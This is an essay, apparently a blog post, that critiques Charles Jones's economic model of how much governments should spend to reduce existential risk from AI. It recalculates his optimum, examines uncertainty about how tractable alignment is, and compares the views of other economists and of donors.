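A simple check casts doubt on the baseline result. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For 340 million Americans, that saves an expected 850,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $8.5 trillion, far less than a year's GDP of about $31 trillion. The first lives saved cost about $26 million each, a little less than the average but still far more than $10 million. On these figures, a government that values only its own citizens' lives should spend nothing.

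The published optimum seems to be so high because the equations use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. Giving up 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP in total, yet Jones values removing all of the removable risk at only about 60% of a year's GDP.

Counting all ten years of cost reduces the product in the zero-spending condition from 4.2 to 0.42. Optimal spending is then zero in the baseline and, by a rough calculation, in about five-sixths of the simulations. This correction follows from the equations in Jones's March 2025 draft but does not appear there.

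Large spending can still be justified after the correction if the risk is higher than the 1% Jones chose to be conservative. The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so spending 15.8% of GDP requires a 10% risk, and a 5% risk gives 8.3%. In the survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With φ and ξ at a half, any spending requires a risk above about 2.4%. The same threshold applies to the more modest claim in Jones's slides that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify.

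### Choosing once when tractability is unknown

The simulations calculate the best amount for each draw as if the government knew which draw was true. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing this, and the average of the 10 million answers is generally not the best budget. The calculations in this part follow from Jones's equations but are not in his paper. They use his published method, so with ten years of costs counted, they apply to a risk of 10%, not 1%.

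Suppose a government thinks φ is equally likely to be 0, meaning no amount of money helps, or 1, meaning money can remove all the risk. It would spend nothing if it knew φ was 0 and 23.2% of GDP if it knew φ was 1, an average of 11.6%.

But φ enters the formula for δ(x) only as a multiplier, so the expected risk at any level of spending is the same as if φ were certain to be 0.5. The government should therefore spend 15.8%, as in the baseline. The 11.6% is what it would spend on average if it could learn φ first. Spending 11.6% without knowing φ loses about 6% of the net benefit.

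Finding out whether alignment is tractable before deciding how much to spend would raise the net benefit by about 54%, so research on that question is valuable to a government as well as to a funder with $100 million to redirect.

By the same shortcut, a government that is 80% sure that money can't help, and otherwise expects it to be able to remove all the risk, should act as if φ were 0.2 and spend 5.9% of GDP. One that is 90% sure should spend nothing, because the remaining 10% chance gives spending some value, but less than that of what people would otherwise buy.

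The shortcut works for the size of the risk and the value of life too, but not for ξ, which is inside the exponential. If money is very effective, spending the first few per cent of GDP removes most of the removable risk, and further spending adds little. A government that gives equal weight to every value in Jones's ranges, and knows that it has ten years, should spend about 11.9% of GDP. This is less than the 15.8% obtained by using the middle of each range, but more than the simulations' average of 8.1%.

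### What the curve leaves out

Jones has a survey to support his figures for the size of the risk, but no comparable evidence for φ and ξ. His ranges for these two cover nearly everything from spending being useless to its being completely effective. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a summary of the paper, noticed that it left out how much risk each dollar removes and asked what Jones had assumed.

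The curve also ignores limits on talent, although 1% of American GDP would pay for more than 1.2 million researchers at $250,000 each.

The model also leaves out the possibility that spending $100 billion a year would do more harm than good, though Jones's formula can include it if φ is negative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that φ is 1, a 25% chance that it is 0 and a 25% chance that it is −1, meaning that unlimited spending would double the risk. The average is then 0.25, and the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP.

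In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" but notes that people knew what they were paying for during the pandemic, whereas it is less clear what spending on AI safety would buy. For comparison, the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on climate change, a threat with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters. Lashkari also warns that surveys of AI researchers may exaggerate the risk, partly because people handle small probabilities badly and are influenced by how a question is framed.

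Lashkari's most important objection is that society can't choose its spending on safety separately from its speed of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development, but Jones takes future income as given. If society reduces the risk mainly by slowing AI down, the delay to cures and economic growth has to be counted too. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, arguing that a dramatic slowdown is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In that case, Jones's optimum mostly supports delay and offers little guidance on research budgets. Justin Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, is more willing to accept the cost of guardrails, since he puts America's investment in AI at only a year or two of GDP growth.

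Lashkari also suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion by having the government plan for the worst plausible probabilities. In Jones's model, this raises spending when the government is unsure about the size of the risk, but lowers it when the government is unsure about tractability. If only the size of the risk is uncertain, between 0 and 2%, the government plans for 2% and spends 23.2% of GDP. If only φ is uncertain, between 0 and 1, the worst case is that spending has no effect, so the government spends nothing.

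Finally, Jones models only one decision about one risk at one date. Lashkari points out that governments would learn about the danger over time and could adjust. The model also doesn't distinguish early spending from late spending, although the order matters a great deal in Gan's model of a company's computing power.

### What governments pay to prevent extinction

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, asks whether people value avoiding extinction as much as Jones assumes. Chevalier tests this against spending on asteroid defence, because an asteroid could also kill everyone and a country that deflects one protects other countries too. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on this defence. Chevalier guesses that the spending halved the chance of an asteroid destroying the country over ten years, a reduction of about 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people,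 that is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

If the value of life in the model were a tenth as high, optimal spending in the baseline case would be zero even by the published method. But low spending doesn't prove that people care so little. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests the public may be bad at judging whether spending matches a very small risk, and expects that judgement to be even harder for AI, where the probability itself is a matter of opinion.

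Governments may also spend too little because each hopes that others will pay. A country that funds alignment research makes everyone safer, including countries that contributed nothing. Chevalier warns that if a country restricts its own AI companies, other countries may take more risks to gain an economic advantage. Jones describes a similar problem among companies, each of which may expect the danger to arrive whether or not it slows down. Among other measures, he suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

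### The price of removing the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner (2026) get much larger figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that humanity should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment AI takes over. This assumes a discount rate of 3% and an AI economy that grows by 30% a year if all goes well. They also consider extinction that comes decades after a takeover, which Jones doesn't.

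Their method explains why the figure is so high. They assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If p is the chance of immediate extinction, g the growth rate and r the discount rate, the result is:

Share of consumption worth giving up = 1 − e<sup>−p(ln C + g/r)</sup>

C is today's consumption divided by the level at which life would have no value. The published results imply that C is about 47,000, which puts that level at roughly a dollar a year. If C were 100 instead, the share would fall from 87.5% to 77%. The result therefore depends less on the value of C, which is debatable, than on the endless rich future that extinction would destroy.

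Growiec and Prettner also report that people should pay at least 10% of consumption a year even if the risks are very low, a case they link to the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophe extremely unlikely. This case assumes that a takeover happens, with a 1% chance of extinction at takeover and a 1% chance of extinction later. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, however, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%. Allowing for that reduces the payment to about 0.14% of consumption a year.

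These figures are prices for removing the risk completely, and they don't show how much of it a given amount of money would remove. Someone might pay 87.5% of their income for a cure and still be right to refuse a treatment that doesn't work. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety and alignment research is "colossal", but that follows only if the research is effective enough, which their calculation doesn't address.

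### From the social optimum to the next dollar

Some readers treat the gap between Jones's optimum and actual spending as a measure of how much good another donation would do. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, compares Jones's range of 1–8% of GDP with about $100 million of worldwide spending in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.)

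Even if Jones's optimum is right, a large gap shows that the next dollar is worth more than it costs, but not how much more. The following calculations, which again use his equations and published method, illustrate this.

| ξ, share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Benefit of the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | $1.40 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | $4.20 |
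| 0.8 | 12.5 | $9.80 |
| 0.99 | 6.9 | $28 |

Society should spend almost the same amount in the first and last rows, but the first dollar does 20 times as much good in the last. When money is very effective, society needs less of it to deal with the problem. A donor who compared causes by the size of their funding gaps could therefore prefer a problem that takes a lot of money to one that money would quickly solve.

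The donor also compares alignment with other gifts, whereas Jones's government compares it with ordinary consumption. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's paper. But the $10 million is the most a government would pay to save a life. In Jones's baseline, saving one through AI safety costs about $26 million if only Americans are counted, or about $1.1 million if the benefit extends to all 8 billion people alive. A donor who accepted the baseline and cared only about people alive today should give to global health.

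However, Jones's curve is a poor guide to small budgets. It is nearly straight at first, so the second billion dollars removes almost as much risk as the first, and neglectedness hardly matters. In the baseline, a $10 million gift lowers the risk by about 0.0000001 percentage points. In the log-uniform example with the rocketry limit, the same gift raised the chance of solving alignment by about 0.03 points. If a solution removed a 0.5% risk of extinction, the gift would lower that risk by 0.00015 points, more than 1,000 times as much as in Jones's model. Nobody has evidence that could settle this disagreement, and the difference matters far more to a donor than whether the social optimum is 1% or 15% of GDP.

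The spending in Jones's model also covers anything else that reduces the risk, including security, regulation and slower development. Society could be spending far too little in total even if alignment research already has more money than its mentors and grantmakers can use well. In that case, a donor might do more good by helping to increase or redirect public spending. A $10 million campaign that raises the chance of a new $1 billion government programme by one percentage point adds $10 million in expected spending. If a dollar spent by the programme does as much good as a dollar from the donor, the campaign is the better gift when it raises the chance by more than one percentage point.
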